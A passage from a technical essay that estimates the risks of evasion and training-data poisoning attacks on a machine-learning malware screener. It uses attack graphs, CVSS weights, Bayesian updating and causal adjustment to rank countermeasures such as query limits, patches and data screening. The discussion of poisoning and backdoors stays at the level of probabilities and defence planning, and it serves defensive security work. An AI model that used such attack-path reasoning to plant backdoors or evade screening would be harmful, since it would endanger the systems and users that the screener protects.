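The calculation gives every other fact a probability of 1, so it assumes an attacker who certainly tries, knows the task and owns suitable substitute data. The result is therefore not the probability of an attack in any particular year. If the chance of such an attacker appearing within a year were 10% (an illustrative figure), the yearly probability would be 6.7%, or more if the attacker can keep trying.

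The published figure of 0.35 for poisoning is probably the weakest in the table, but the true figure would have to be about twice as high to change the ranking. The attacker gets write access with probability 0.71 × 0.61 = 0.433. If poisoning then succeeds with probability q, its risk is 0.433 × q × 0.66, which exceeds 0.201 when q is above 0.704.

### An equation with its values reversed

The 2021 paper contains an error in the formula behind that figure of 0.35. Its Equation 2, for ordinary software flaws, sensibly assigns 0.35 to high complexity and 0.71 to low complexity, since complex attacks fail more often. Equation 3, for attacks on ML, replaces complexity with performance but still assigns 0.35 to high and 0.71 to low, so an attack that performs badly gets a higher value than one that performs well. In their demonstration, Bitton and colleagues rate the poisoning attack's performance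 as low but use 0.35, the value Equation 3 assigns to high performance.

Taken literally, Equation 3 gives poisoning a risk of 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.71 × 0.66 = 0.203. The risk of evasion stays at 0.201, because a medium rating is 0.61 in either order. Poisoning would then rank first by less than 1%.

The equation almost certainly contains a copying error. Its left-hand side still has the label for traditional software flaws from Equation 2, and the demonstration uses the values in the sensible order. The published ranking is therefore unaffected, but software that follows the printed formula would produce the opposite ranking. Bitton and colleagues published a journal version in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2023. Anyone who programs the formula from either version should first check that an attack that performs well gets a higher probability than one that performs badly.

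### Severity scores are not frequencies

The numbers 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71 are weights from the CVSS formula for severity, so putting them in the right order does not make them measured success rates. Singhal and Ou show the formula applied to a flaw in an antivirus program: 20 × 0.35 × 0.704 × 0.395 = 1.9, where 0.35 stands for high complexity, 0.704 for the absence of a login and 0.395 for an attack that only a local user can carry out. The result is the flaw's exploitability on a scale from 0 to 10 and is used to calculate the severity score.

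Other researchers convert the same ratings into quite different probabilities. Singhal and Ou use 0.9 for low complexity, 0.6 for medium and 0.2 for high. In *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs*, Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray divide the exploitability score by 10. For a flaw that an attacker can exploit over the network without logging in, this gives almost 1 at low complexity and 0.86 at medium. The next table applies each conversion to the two software flaws in the example system, assuming that neither requires a login. The figures for the attacks on the model stay at 0.61 and 0.35.

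| Conversion | Probability of write access | Risk of poisoning | Poisoning ranks first if it succeeds more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitton and colleagues | 0.433 | 0.100 | 70.4% |
| Singhal and Ou | 0.540 | 0.125 | 56.5% |
| Poolsappasit and colleagues | 0.859 | 0.198 | 35.5% |

Evasion has a risk of 0.201 in every row. With the last conversion, the two paths are nearly tied, though nothing about the system or its attackers has changed. None of the three conversions is based on counts of real attacks, so choosing between them is largely a matter of judgement. Bitton and colleagues do have a good reason to leave out the ratings for network access and logins, because the graph already represents both.

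If attackers exploited 1.4% of all recorded software flaws in real attacks (an illustrative figure), even the lowest of the three CVSS weights, 0.35, would be 25 times that rate.

The 1.4% is the share of all recorded flaws that attackers exploit, while 0.35 is supposed to be the chance that an attacker who tries a particular flaw succeeds. An analyst would also be wrong to multiply 1.4% by itself for the two flaws on the poisoning path and dismiss the path because the result is only 0.02%. A flaw that lets strangers run code on a public web server attracts far more attention than the average flaw, and an intruder who has taken over that server has a strong reason to try the next flaw. A share of this kind is more useful as a starting point for estimating how likely anyone is to attempt the first step. The analyst can raise it if the flaw is exposed to the Internet or if a ready-made exploit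 is circulating.

Such counts are scarce for attacks on ML. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), a survey of 139 practitioners, notes that little is known about how often these attacks occur in practice. In its sample, the survey found no characteristic of an organisation that predicted its exposure to threats. So a company can't tell whether it is a likely target by looking up the rate for firms of its size or industry.

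### Skilled attackers and independent steps

Multiplying the probabilities along a path assumes that success at one step is independent of success at the next. This is doubtful, because an attacker who can exploit the Apache flaw is probably better than average at SQL injection too. Skill is a common cause of success at every step, so it is a confounder.

To see how much this matters, suppose half of all attackers are skilled. The probabilities below for the two groups are illustrative, but their averages match the published figures.

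| Step | Skilled attackers | Unskilled attackers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache flaw | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Injection flaw | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Poisoning | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Whole path | 0.513 | 0.015 | 0.264 |

Multiplying the three averages gives 0.152, but the true probability of the path is 0.264, which is 74% higher. The product is too low because unskilled attackers are more likely to fail at each step, so the share of skilled attackers rises from 50% at the start to 67% among those who get past Apache and 85% among those who reach the training data. Attackers who get as far as poisoning therefore succeed 53% of the time, rather than the 35% average for all attackers.

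With these figures, the risk of poisoning rises to 0.174, still below that of evasion. A stronger link between the steps could reverse the ranking. A path can't be more likely than its least likely step, which here has a probability of 0.35. If every attacker capable of the poisoning step could also manage the break-in, the path would reach that probability and the risk would be 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.231. That assumption is extreme but not absurd, since preparing poisoned data may well require more expertise than exploiting two known flaws.

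At OR nodes, skill has the opposite effect. Suppose that evasion succeeds for 90% of skilled attackers and 32% of unskilled ones, which keeps its average at 0.61. The poisoning path has a probability of 0.264. An analyst who treats the two paths as independent would calculate a 0.713 probability that at least one succeeds. The correct figure is 0.641, because the same attackers tend to succeed on both paths.

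Attack steps may also have other common causes. One stolen administrator password may give an attacker access to several machines. If the same overworked team maintains the web server and the feature store, finding an unpatched flaw on one makes it more likely that the other has one too. The analyst can add a variable to the causal model for each common cause, with arrows to all the steps it affects.

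### Updating the estimates after an alert

A Bayesian attack graph can represent these common causes, and analysts can update its estimates when new evidence arrives. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its parents' values. For example, the table for the poisoning step could have separate rows for skilled and unskilled attackers.

Poolsappasit and colleagues illustrate the method with a file server. The administrator believes that a remote attacker is active with probability 0.7. An active attacker can exploit a flaw in the server's login software with probability 0.70, which always leads to control of the server. They can also exploit a flaw in its file-transfer software with probability 0.85, which leads to control 65% of the time. The probability that the attacker controls the server is

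0.7 × (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.85 × 0.65) = 0.606

The probability that they have exploited the login flaw is 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.49. If the administrator then finds that someone has taken over the server, Bayes' theorem gives

P(login flaw exploited | server taken over) = 1 × 0.49 / 0.606 = 0.81

The discovery also raises the probability of an active attacker from 0.7 to 1, because nothing else in the graph could have caused the takeover.

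The method also works with evidence that is less certain. Suppose that in any given month there is a 10% chance that an attacker tries the poisoning path in the example system. A monitor on the feature store raises an alert in 80% of the months in which an attacker alters the data, and in 5% of the others. All these figures are illustrative. Before any alert, the probability of an altered store is 0.1 × 0.433 = 4.3%. After one it is

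0.043 × 0.8 / (0.043 × 0.8 + 0.957 × 0.05) = 42%

The new evidence raises the estimates for both earlier and later steps on the path. The probability that the attacker controls the web server rises from 7% to 44%, and the probability that the attacker gets a poisoned model into service rises from 1.5% to 15%. If the analyst includes skill, using the figures for the two groups, the probability of a poisoned model in service is 24% instead of 15%, because an attacker who has reached the feature store is probably skilled. An estimate that ignored skill would therefore be too low when the company had to decide how urgently to respond.

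Poolsappasit and colleagues simulated two attacks on the mail server of a test network with eight hosts and assigned hypothetical gains and losses to the possible outcomes. The expected result fell from a gain of 622 units to a loss of 398. The probability that the attacker would target the administrator's machine rose sharply, which changed the order of priorities.

If a table gives a step zero probability when its known conditions are absent, then evidence of that step proves that the conditions hold. In the example system, an altered feature store would prove that the attacker controls the web server. If the attacker had instead used an unknown flaw in the prediction service, the company would investigate the wrong machine. Poolsappasit and colleagues suggest replacing such zeros with small positive values to allow for unknown flaws.

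Their printed formula for several pieces of evidence has a more serious fault, because it treats the pieces as independent of one another. Take an attack with a prior probability of 10% and two alerts, each with an 80% chance of going off during an attack and a 5% chance otherwise. The formula gives

0.1 × 0.8² / 0.125² = 4.1

This is impossible for a probability. The alerts are not independent, because an attack makes both more likely. If they are independent only in their false alarms, the right answer is 97%. It is even lower if something harmless, such as a backup job, can set off both alerts. A Bayesian network that includes these causes handles the dependence correctly, so the error comes from the shortcut, not the general method.

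Bayesian attack graphs also need many probabilities and a lot of computation. A step with ten conditions, like the poisoning rule, needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations of parent values, although the AND and OR rules can fill in most of them. Poolsappasit and colleagues' program tried all combinations of node values, so its running time doubled with every added node. A later paper, *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, by Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, proposes more efficient algorithms that still give exact answers.

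But faster algorithms don't supply the missing probabilities. *Continuous Quantitative Risk Management in Smart Grids Using Attack Defense Trees* describes such probabilities as extremely hard to get for systems assembled from many services, some of which outside companies run. Its method uses simpler trees instead. Many production ML systems fit that description, for example when an outside supplier labels the training data.

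### Ranges and break-even values

The three decimal places in a risk of 0.201 arguably suggest far more precision than the number has, since it comes from the ratings "medium" and "tampering". Singhal and Ou themselves list the coarseness of CVSS ratings among the obstacles to this kind of analysis.

One option is to replace each number with a range. Suppose the analyst believes evasion succeeds 40% to 90% of the time, exploiting the Apache flaw 50% to 90%, exploiting the injection flaw 30% to 85%, and poisoning 10% to 60%. With these illustrative ranges, the risk of evasion is between 0.13 and 0.30, and the risk of poisoning is between 0.01 and 0.30. The ranges overlap, so the ranking isn't certain. But poisoning reaches the top of its range only if all three of its steps are as easy as the analyst thinks possible.

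Break-even values are often more useful because they show which uncertainties could change the ranking. In the table, one published figure changes at a time while the others stay fixed.

| Figure | Published value | Poisoning ranks first if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Success of poisoning, given write access | 0.35 | above 0.70 |
| Success of evasion | 0.61 | below 0.30 |
| Probability of write access | 0.433 | above 0.87 |
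| Success with the Apache flaw | 0.71 | no possible value |
| Success with the injection flaw | 0.61 | no possible value |
| Harm of poisoning compared with evasion | 2 times | above 4 times |
| Attempts at poisoning for each attempt at evasion | 1 (assumed) | above 2 |

The analyst doesn't need to refine the estimate for the Apache flaw, since poisoning would still rank second even if exploiting the flaw always succeeded. The comparison of harms deserves more attention. Evasion and poisoning both end with a malicious file judged "benign", but poisoning gets twice the harm because it can also make the model useless. An attacker who wants to get one file past the screener has no reason to break the model, since that would attract attention. If the harms are equal, the risk of poisoning falls to 0.05, and it can't overtake evasion even if the poisoning step always works.

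On the other hand, the attacker may want to get more than one file through. If poisoning plants a backdoor, every file that contains the trigger gets through until the company notices, whereas an attacker who relies on evasion may have to prepare each file separately. If a company expects a backdoor to let through ten times as many files as evasion, and each file to do similar damage, it should rank poisoning first. The published impact ratings don't reflect this difference because they cover only the type of harm, not its extent.

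Changing one figure at a time makes the ranking look more stable than it is. Suppose poisoning succeeds half the time and does three times as much harm as evasion. Neither figure reaches its break-even value, but together they raise the risk of poisoning to 0.433 × 0.50 × 0.99 = 0.214, which ranks first. The analyst should therefore also test plausible combinations of changes.

The company can measure some of these figures itself. For example, its own staff could attempt the poisoning attack 20 times on a copy of the training server. If 7 attempts succeeded, the estimate would be 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 59%. The whole interval lies below the break-even value of 70%, so 20 trials would be enough for this comparison. They would not be enough under the conversion by Poolsappasit and colleagues, where the break-even value of 35.5% falls inside the interval. The result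 also depends on whether the staff are as skilled as the attackers who would get that far. Such a test cannot measure how often anyone will try each path.

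## Predicting what a countermeasure will change

The risks of 0.201 for evasion and 0.100 for poisoning apply to the example system as it stands. Before the company pays for a countermeasure, it wants to know what those risks would be with the countermeasure in place. A countermeasure is an intervention, so an analyst with a sound causal model can change one variable or rule, leave the others alone and recalculate. An analyst who instead compared companies that already use the countermeasure with companies that don't could get even the direction of the effect wrong.

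### Finding a limit and installing one

A query limit caps the number of files a client can submit per day. It should make evasion harder, because an attacker who can't read the model needs queries to estimate its gradient. Let L mean that a service has a query limit, H that it suffers a harmful incident within a year, and T that attackers are targeting it.

P(H | L) is the probability of an incident among services that have a limit, while P(H | do(L)) is the probability of an incident if every service were given a limit, regardless of what its owner would have chosen. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) explains that an intervention removes from the graph every arrow into the variable it sets, because the variable's usual causes no longer determine it.

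In a hypothetical example, attackers target half of 1,000 file-screening services. Companies under attack have more reason to install limits, so 80% of the targeted services have them, compared with 20% of the others.

| | Incidents with limits | Incidents without limits |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted services | 80 of 400 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Other services | 2 of 100 (2%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| All services | 82 of 500 (16.4%) | 56 of 500 (11.2%) |

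Limits halve the incident rate in both groups, yet in the bottom row the services with limits have a higher incident rate. Being targeted is a confounder because it makes a company more likely both to install a limit and to have an incident. An analyst who saw only the bottom row might advise the company to remove its limits.

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, explains why it seems impossible. An action that raises the probability of an event in every subgroup must also raise it in the whole population, provided that the action doesn't change the subgroups' relative sizes. People read the bottom row as the effect of an action, and no action could have that effect unless it also changed how many services attackers target.

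### The adjustment formula

The probability of any combination of the three variables is a product of three factors:

P(t) × P(L | t) × P(H | L, t)

Here t stands for either value of T. Installing limits everywhere removes the middle factor, which describes how companies used to decide. The other two stay the same, because the installation changes neither the share of targeted services nor the way incidents depend on limits and targeting. Adding up over both values of t gives the adjustment formula:

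P(H | do(L)) = Σₜ P(H | L, t) P(t)

For the 1,000 services, this comes to

with limits: 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 11%

without limits: 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 22%

Limits halve incidents. The raw figure of 16.4% comes from applying the wrong weights to the same two rates (0.20 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2), because 80% of the services that chose limits were targets.

The formula holds if the variables in the adjustment meet the backdoor criterion. They must block every path between L and H that begins with an arrow into L, and none of them may be an effect of L. The data must also contain services with and without limits in each group. If every targeted service had a limit, an analyst could not use the data to estimate what happens to targeted services without one.

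Adjusting for an extra variable can hide a countermeasure's effect. Suppose the analyst also adjusts for whether an attacker got enough queries to estimate the gradient. Query limits work mainly by preventing that, so among the services where attackers did get enough queries, those with limits may do no better than those without. The analyst would then wrongly conclude that limits are useless.

Selecting the wrong cases can also make a countermeasure look more effective than it is. For example, a limit might do nothing except raise an alarm in 30% of services, while 10% of services, independently of the alarms, have an incident with or without the limit. If a consultancy investigates every alarm and incident, 100% of the services in its files without limits will have had incidents, but only 27% of those with limits (0.10 / 0.37), because the alarms add harmless cases.

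In security, T is usually hidden because a company often doesn't know that attackers are interested in it. The analyst can sometimes adjust for another variable on the same path instead. If companies install limits because of their industry, and attackers also choose targets by industry, adjusting for industry is enough. But if companies also react to signs of an attack, that path stays open.

Adjusting for an imperfect measure of T may not help much. Suppose a threat report correctly classifies 80% of targeted services and 80% of untargeted ones. Adjusting for the report instead of T gives estimates of 15.0% with limits and 14.1% without, so limits still look slightly harmful. If the report classifies 90% of each group correctly, the estimates are 13.5% and 16.9%. Limits then correctly appear beneficial, but the estimated benefit is less than a third of its true size.

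### Protection and incidents in real surveys

The reversal also appears in real data. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues analysed a compulsory survey of Israeli companies, using the 993 that knew of a government directive on cyber defence. In an ordinary regression, each additional security measure was associated with 2.3 percentage points more incidents, even after controlling for company size, industry and online activity.

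Attractive targets may buy more protection, as in the query-limit example, but companies also buy it after an attack. Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, matched 102 American organisations hit by ransomware in 2019 or 2020 with 102 similar ones that were not. In 2018 the two groups had products for an average of 1.54 and 1.51 of NIST's five basic security functions. By 2022 the attacked organisations averaged 2.42 and the others 1.93. Anyone who surveyed them in 2022 without asking for dates would have found that the better-protected organisations were more likely to have been attacked.

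Gandal and colleagues dealt with both problems by using an instrumental variable, which changes how much protection a company has but affects incidents in no other way. They used whether a company said it had fully implemented the directive, which dated from 2017, well before the incidents in the survey. Companies that said they had used 15.8 measures on average, and 42% of them had an incident. The others used 14.7 measures on average, and 49% had an incident. If the extra 1.1 measures account for the whole gap of 7 percentage points, each measure lowers the probability of an incident by about 6 points. The estimate from the full regression is 4.7 points. For the riskiest companies, they estimate that adopting all six basic measures, such as two-factor authentication and prompt updates, cuts the probability of an incident from 80% to 42%.

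I would not lean on the exact size of that effect.

The 95% interval for the 4.7-point reduction in incidents runs from a reduction of about 10 points to an increase of 1 point. The instrument is also open to doubt, because Gandal and colleagues treat it as a sign of vigilance, and a vigilant company may do other useful things that the survey didn't count. They worry more about companies that implemented the directive because of an attack, which would make their estimate too small. They draw no conclusions about individual measures, so a company can't use their result to decide whether to install query limits.

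*SoK*, Woods and Böhme's review of attempts to quantify cyber risk, shows that simple statistics link higher security spending, and even applying updates, to more break-ins. Once studies account for threat and exposure, the level of security becomes important in explaining who gets compromised. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025) found that no single protective technology meaningfully predicted incidents in Canadian data. This is only weak evidence that the technologies don't work, because a bias in the opposite direction can cancel out a real benefit.

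Sometimes the data aren't enough to determine even the direction of an effect. *CauSec* (2026) applied causal inference to tools that scan programs for vulnerabilities. For one of them, CryptoGuard, the estimated effect was positive or negative depending on which of three estimation methods was used, and adding simulated hidden confounders changed the result. In such a case, the analyst should report that the direction is unknown and get better data if the decision matters.

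### Fixing a value and changing a rule

Some countermeasures fix a variable at one value. Patching the Apache flaw sets "flaw present" to 0, and no attacker's skill can set it back. Others leave the variable dependent on its causes but change how it depends on them. Training the model on adversarial examples, for instance, may make evasion less likely to succeed without ruling it out. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) calls these hard and soft interventions. If the original rule is V = f(causes, U), then

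hard: V = v

soft: V = g(causes, U)

A hard intervention is the special case in which the new rule is a constant.

A hard intervention does not always reduce risk more than a soft one. In the example system, an attacker who tries both paths succeeds on at least one with probability 0.669, assuming the paths are independent. Patching Apache closes the poisoning path entirely but lowers this probability only to 0.61, because evasion remains possible. If hardening the model halves the success rate of evasion to 0.305 (an illustrative figure), the probability falls to 1 − 0.695 × 0.848 = 0.41.

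The distinction also affects how the analyst enters a query limit. The table of removals lists direct evasion as broken once the attacker has only limited query access, which is correct if the limit leaves too few queries for any evasion attack. If the limit only makes success less likely, the analyst should keep the path in the graph and lower its probability.

An intervention can also depend on circumstances. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell write do(X = g(Z)) for a policy that sets X according to Z, such as giving a drug only to patients with a high temperature. If the 1,000 services installed limits only where attackers were active, the incident rate would be 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 12%. This policy is almost as effective as installing limits everywhere, which gives 11%, and it inconveniences half as many services, but it requires knowing T.

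Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym (2025), in *Causality and Decision-making*, develop a logic for security modelling in which an intervention replaces the rules of some components and leaves the rest unchanged. Each component's rule determines its next behaviour from its current behaviour and those of the components that influence it. In their smallest example, one component cycles through three behaviours, and another switches only when that component is in its second behaviour. If a new rule holds the cycling component at its first behaviour, the other never switches.

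They contrast this with structural causal models, where they say interventions only fix values. This overstates the difference, because soft interventions and conditional policies are well established in those models. Their logic also has no probabilities, so it could show whether a query limit rules out an incident, but not that the limit lowers the incident rate from 22% to 11%. A new rule may use only the components already in Inf(c), so if a countermeasure makes the training server check its data against a trusted copy on another machine, the analyst has to include that dependency from the start.

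More useful for a large system is their condition for analysing one part alone. Divide the components into two overlapping sets, C₁ and C₂, that together cover the system. The overlap is an interface if

Inf(c) ⊆ C₁ ∩ C₂ for every c in the overlap

Inf(c) ⊆ Cᵢ for every other c in Cᵢ

Each side of the division depends only on itself and the interface, and the interface depends on neither side. Interventions don't add influences, so a division that meets this condition still meets it after any intervention.

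The feature store in the example system does not meet this condition, because an intruder on the web server can change what the store holds. It therefore cannot serve as the interface, even though it seems a natural boundary between the company's website and its machine learning. If the network had no connection between the web server and the store, the two firewalls could serve as the interface, with the web server on one side and all the machine-learning components on the other, as long as no intruder could reconfigure the firewalls. The company could then replace its website software without analysing the poisoning path again.

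### When an attack graph can be read causally

All these calculations assume that deleting or changing part of the graph predicts the effect of the corresponding change to the system. For an attack graph, this assumption holds only under two conditions.

Each arrow must represent a real mechanism, so that changing the cause alone would change the effect. Most of MulVAL's arrows do, because they come from rules about how software and networks behave. For example, closing an opening in a firewall stops the traffic through it. The arrow from query access to a successful poisoning attack is more doubtful, because an attacker without query access might still succeed if a customer uploads the attacker's file.

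Graphs estimated from records need more care. *Toward an Empirical Probabilistic Risk Manifestation Model of Organizational Cybersecurity in SMEs* (2026) uses security assessments of small and medium-sized companies to link security functions to exposure, attacks and outcomes. The resulting model looks much like an attack graph, but the paper describes its links as associations, not causal effects. A company could use the model to see which problems tend to occur together, but not to predict what fixing one of them would do.

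In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) learn a causal model from past monitoring data and use it to restrict what an automated defence may do. Their system had a false-positive rate of 1.8%, against 8.4% for the best of three earlier systems. This is good evidence that it detects attacks, but a system can detect attacks from correlations alone, so the arrows in the causal model still need a separate test.

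The other requirement is modularity, which means that changing one mechanism must leave the others intact. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example of a garden hose. Turning it on wets the ground but doesn't change how rain wets it. Without modularity, the mathematics of do-expressions no longer applies. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) points to the immune system as a case where modularity fails, because the body may change its response to a virus without any outside intervention. Modularity can also fail in security, because attackers and customers adapt.

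Suppose the company limits queries on its main screening service but still runs an older one without limits. Some large customers find the limit too low and send their files to the old service. With illustrative figures, the main service lets through 10 malicious files per million before the limit and 5 after it, and the old service lets through 25. If a share s of the files moves, the overall rate becomes

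5 × (1 − s) + 25 × s = 5 + 20s

This exceeds the original 10 when more than a quarter of the files have moved. The company is then worse off, even though the limit works as designed on the main service. To predict this, the analyst needs a variable for which service customers use and an arrow from the limit to that variable.

Countermeasures can also create attack steps. Surridge, Senior and Guthrie (2025), in *Cybersecurity*, write threats as structural equations in which a control can block one threat and trigger another. A password blocks access without a login, but it also lets in anyone who steals it and locks out users who forget it. Similarly, with a daily query limit, an attacker who can pose as a customer could use up that customer's allowance, and the service would then refuse to screen the customer's real files. An analyst who only deletes arrows when adding a countermeasure will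 miss such steps.

### What red teams and staged rollouts add

A red team is a group of testers who attack a system with its owner's permission. They decide when to attack and whether the limit is on, so targeting can't confound the comparison. For example, they could try to get the same set of malicious files past a copy of the prediction service, with the limit on for a random half of the attempts. The difference in success rates estimates how the limit affects attackers of similar skill. Records can't provide this estimate for a countermeasure not yet installed or an attack too new to appear in them.

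The testers can also check for modularity by seeing whether the limit changes other steps, such as what the monitoring system detects. But no customers use the copy, so the test won't show that some would move to the old service. It also won't show whether real attackers would give up or go elsewhere.

For that, the company has to try the limit on real customers. Comparing incidents before and after gives weak evidence, because something else may have changed at the same time. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025), itself a before-and-after study of security improvements, says that establishing causation would require comparison organisations, and recommends a stepped-wedge design. In this design, every group starts without the countermeasure, and the groups adopt it one after another. If the company draws the order at random, it can compare customers with and without the limit in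 the same month, so a general rise or fall in attacks affects both. Randomisation also removes the need for adjustment, as Pearl, Glymour and Jewell show, because nothing about the customers influences who gets the limit.

Such trials need more participants when incidents are rare. A simple randomised comparison needs about 180 services in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 22% to 11% at the usual 5% significance level. If only 2% of customers have an incident in a year and the limit halves that, the comparison needs about 2,300 customers in each group. A company with fewer customers could measure something more frequent, such as how many queries suspicious clients manage to make, but it would have to assume that fewer queries lead to fewer incidents.

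The company should count each customer's incidents wherever the customer sends files, or it will miss those on the old service. Attackers who switch victims are harder to account for. Suppose two equal groups of customers each have 20 incidents a year, and limits on one group merely shift five of its incidents to the other. The protected group then has 15 incidents and the unprotected group 25. Comparing the groups suggests a 40% reduction, but the total is still 40, and limits for everyone might prevent nothing. One remedy is to randomise whole regions or industries, if attackers rarely move between them.

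## Choosing countermeasures on a budget

Once the company can predict what each countermeasure would change in the example system, it has to decide which ones to buy. If B is the budget, the selection problem is to find the set S of countermeasures that

minimises expected loss(S), subject to cost(S) ≤ B

Expected loss(S) is the expected loss after the company has applied every countermeasure in S. The analyst has to calculate it for whole sets because the benefits of individual countermeasures don't simply add up.

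### Four options

Suppose the company is considering four countermeasures, including query limits and screening software that rejects suspicious examples before each training run. The costs of all four are illustrative, as are the effects of these two.

| Option | Cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| L: query limits | 3 | Evasion succeeds with probability 0.20 instead of 0.61 |
| W: patching the web server | 1 | Removes the Apache flaw |
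| F: fixing the feature store | 1 | Removes the injection flaw |
| D: screening the training data | 2 | Poisoning succeeds with probability 0.10 instead of 0.35 |

Let each letter be 1 if the company buys the option and 0 if it doesn't. For an attacker who tries both paths once, with independent results,

evasion = 0.61 − 0.41L

poisoning path = 0.71(1 − W) × 0.61(1 − F) × (0.35 − 0.25D)

any success = 1 − (1 − evasion) × (1 − poisoning path)

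| Purchase | Cost | Chance of any success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.669 |
| Patch or feature store fix | 1 | 0.610 |
| Patch and feature store fix | 2 | 0.610 |
| Screening | 2 | 0.627 |
| Limits | 3 | 0.321 |
| Limits and patch | 4 | 0.200 |
| Limits and screening | 5 | 0.235 |

With a budget of 4, the company should buy the limits and one of the two fixes. A larger budget wouldn't help, because the remaining 0.200 chance of a successful attack comes entirely from evasion, and the other options only affect poisoning. A budget of 2 is no better than a budget of 1, but a third unit lowers that chance by 0.289. A manager with 2 units should therefore either spend only 1 or ask for a third.

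### Substitutes and complements

Two countermeasures are substitutes if buying one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. The patch and the feature store fix are perfect substitutes in this graph. The poisoning path needs both flaws, so fixing either one reduces its probability to zero, and fixing the other has no further effect. Screening is also a substitute for the patch, because it lowers the chance that any attack succeeds by 0.042 on its own but by nothing after the patch.

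Limits and the patch are complements. The patch makes a difference only when poisoning would have succeeded and evasion would have failed, so its value is

0.152 × (1 − probability of evasion)

This is 0.152 × 0.39 = 0.059 without limits and 0.152 × 0.80 = 0.121 with them. When evasion usually works, closing the other path rarely prevents a successful attack.

This result assumes that one success is as bad as two, which is reasonable if the attacker needs to get only one ransomware file past the screener. If each success does its own damage, the risks of the two paths add up to 0.301, and the patch removes 0.100 of that with or without limits. Limits and the patch are then no longer complements, but the two fixes still duplicate each other.

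The second fix can still be useful as a backup. If each fix has a 10% chance of not working (an illustrative figure), adding the second fix to limits and the patch lowers the chance of any success from 0.212 to 0.201. The fixes also differ on the possible third path, through the prediction service. If an attacker could take over that service with probability 0.35, limits with the patch would leave a 0.260 chance of success, while limits with the feature store fix would still leave 0.200. If both fixes cost the same, the company should therefore fix the feature store first.

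### Searching for the best set

A common shortcut is to buy the countermeasure with the largest benefit per unit of cost, recalculate the benefits, and repeat. This works in the example, where limits come first, with a benefit of 0.116 per unit of cost, followed by either fix, at 0.121.

The shortcut can fail badly when countermeasures are complements. Suppose both paths were certain to succeed, and closing each cost 1 unit. Closing only one would leave the chance of a successful attack at 100%, so each closure would score zero under the shortcut. If the company could also spend 2 units on a clean-up service that reduces the harm by 10%, the shortcut would select that service, even though the same 2 units would have closed both paths and removed the whole risk. The shortcut is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible reduction if returns only ever diminish and all options cost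 the same, but this guarantee doesn't hold for complements.

With four options, the company can check all 16 sets, but 40 options give about a trillion. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) studies such problems for Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions in company networks. The thesis shows that every version it considers is computationally intractable, meaning that no known method solves all large cases exactly in reasonable time. Ngo therefore uses exact methods for smaller cases and approximations and machine learning for larger ones.

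An earlier method comes from the same university group as the machine-learning extension of MulVAL. Stan, Bitton and colleagues (2019), in *Heuristic Approach Towards Countermeasure Selection using Attack Graphs*, avoid rebuilding the attack graph for every set. They turn it once into a risk equation in which each countermeasure is a switch, equal to 0 if the company buys it and 1 if it doesn't. In their example, an outsider tries to crash a database server that has two flaws:

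risk = 0.37 × C₁C₂C₄C₅ + 0.65 × C₁C₂C₃

A $10 patch sets C₃ to 0 and leaves a risk of 0.37. A new $20 rule in the server's own firewall sets C₁ to 0, which removes both terms. A $500 network firewall does no more than the $20 rule.

When no countermeasures are bought, the equation gives a risk of 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1. The worked example omits the correction for double counting in the paper's general formula; including it gives a risk of 0.78. The firewall rule looks like good value partly because the equation has no term for legitimate traffic that the rule might block. The switches can represent only hard interventions, so query limits and screening would need factors like those in the equations for the example system.

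Stan and colleagues search the sets by starting with every countermeasure in place and removing one at a time until the rest fit the budget. They use the A* algorithm, which always continues from the set with the lowest sum of current risk and estimated further risk from the removals still to come. If the estimate is never too high, the first set within budget that A* selects is the best one. Starting from the full set also avoids the problem with two certain paths, because reopening either path immediately raises the risk. In the example system, removing screening and one of the fixes adds no risk and leaves limits and the other fix, at a cost of 4.

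The choice of objective matters as much as the search. *Continuous Quantitative Risk Management in Smart Grids Using Attack Defense Trees* offers several objectives, including the lowest cost for covering a chosen set of attacks, the largest reduction in risk and the highest return on investment. Maximising return on investment can favour small purchases. If harms are additive, the patch removes 0.100 of risk per unit of cost, compared with 0.045 for limits and 0.059 for both together. A company that maximised its return would therefore buy only the patch, which does not reduce the larger risk.

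### Attackers who adapt

So far the attacker has tried both paths regardless of the company's defences. A real attacker who finds one path harder may switch to the other. The smart-grid method allows for this by assuming a "smart adversary", who takes the branch with the highest risk at every OR node. If this attacker makes one attempt and ignores the cost of attacking, the company's problem becomes

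minimise over S the maximum over paths of (probability × harm), subject to cost(S) ≤ B

| Purchase | Cost | Risk of evasion | Risk of poisoning | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.201 | 0.100 | 0.201 |
| Patch | 1 | 0.201 | 0 | 0.201 |
| Limits | 3 | 0.066 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Limits and patch | 4 | 0.066 | 0 | 0.066 |
| Limits and screening | 5 | 0.066 | 0.029 | 0.066 |

Limits cut the risk of evasion by two thirds, but the expected loss falls only by half because the attacker switches to poisoning. The patch alone does not reduce the loss, since this attacker would choose evasion anyway. With limits in place, it lowers the loss from 0.100 to 0.066.

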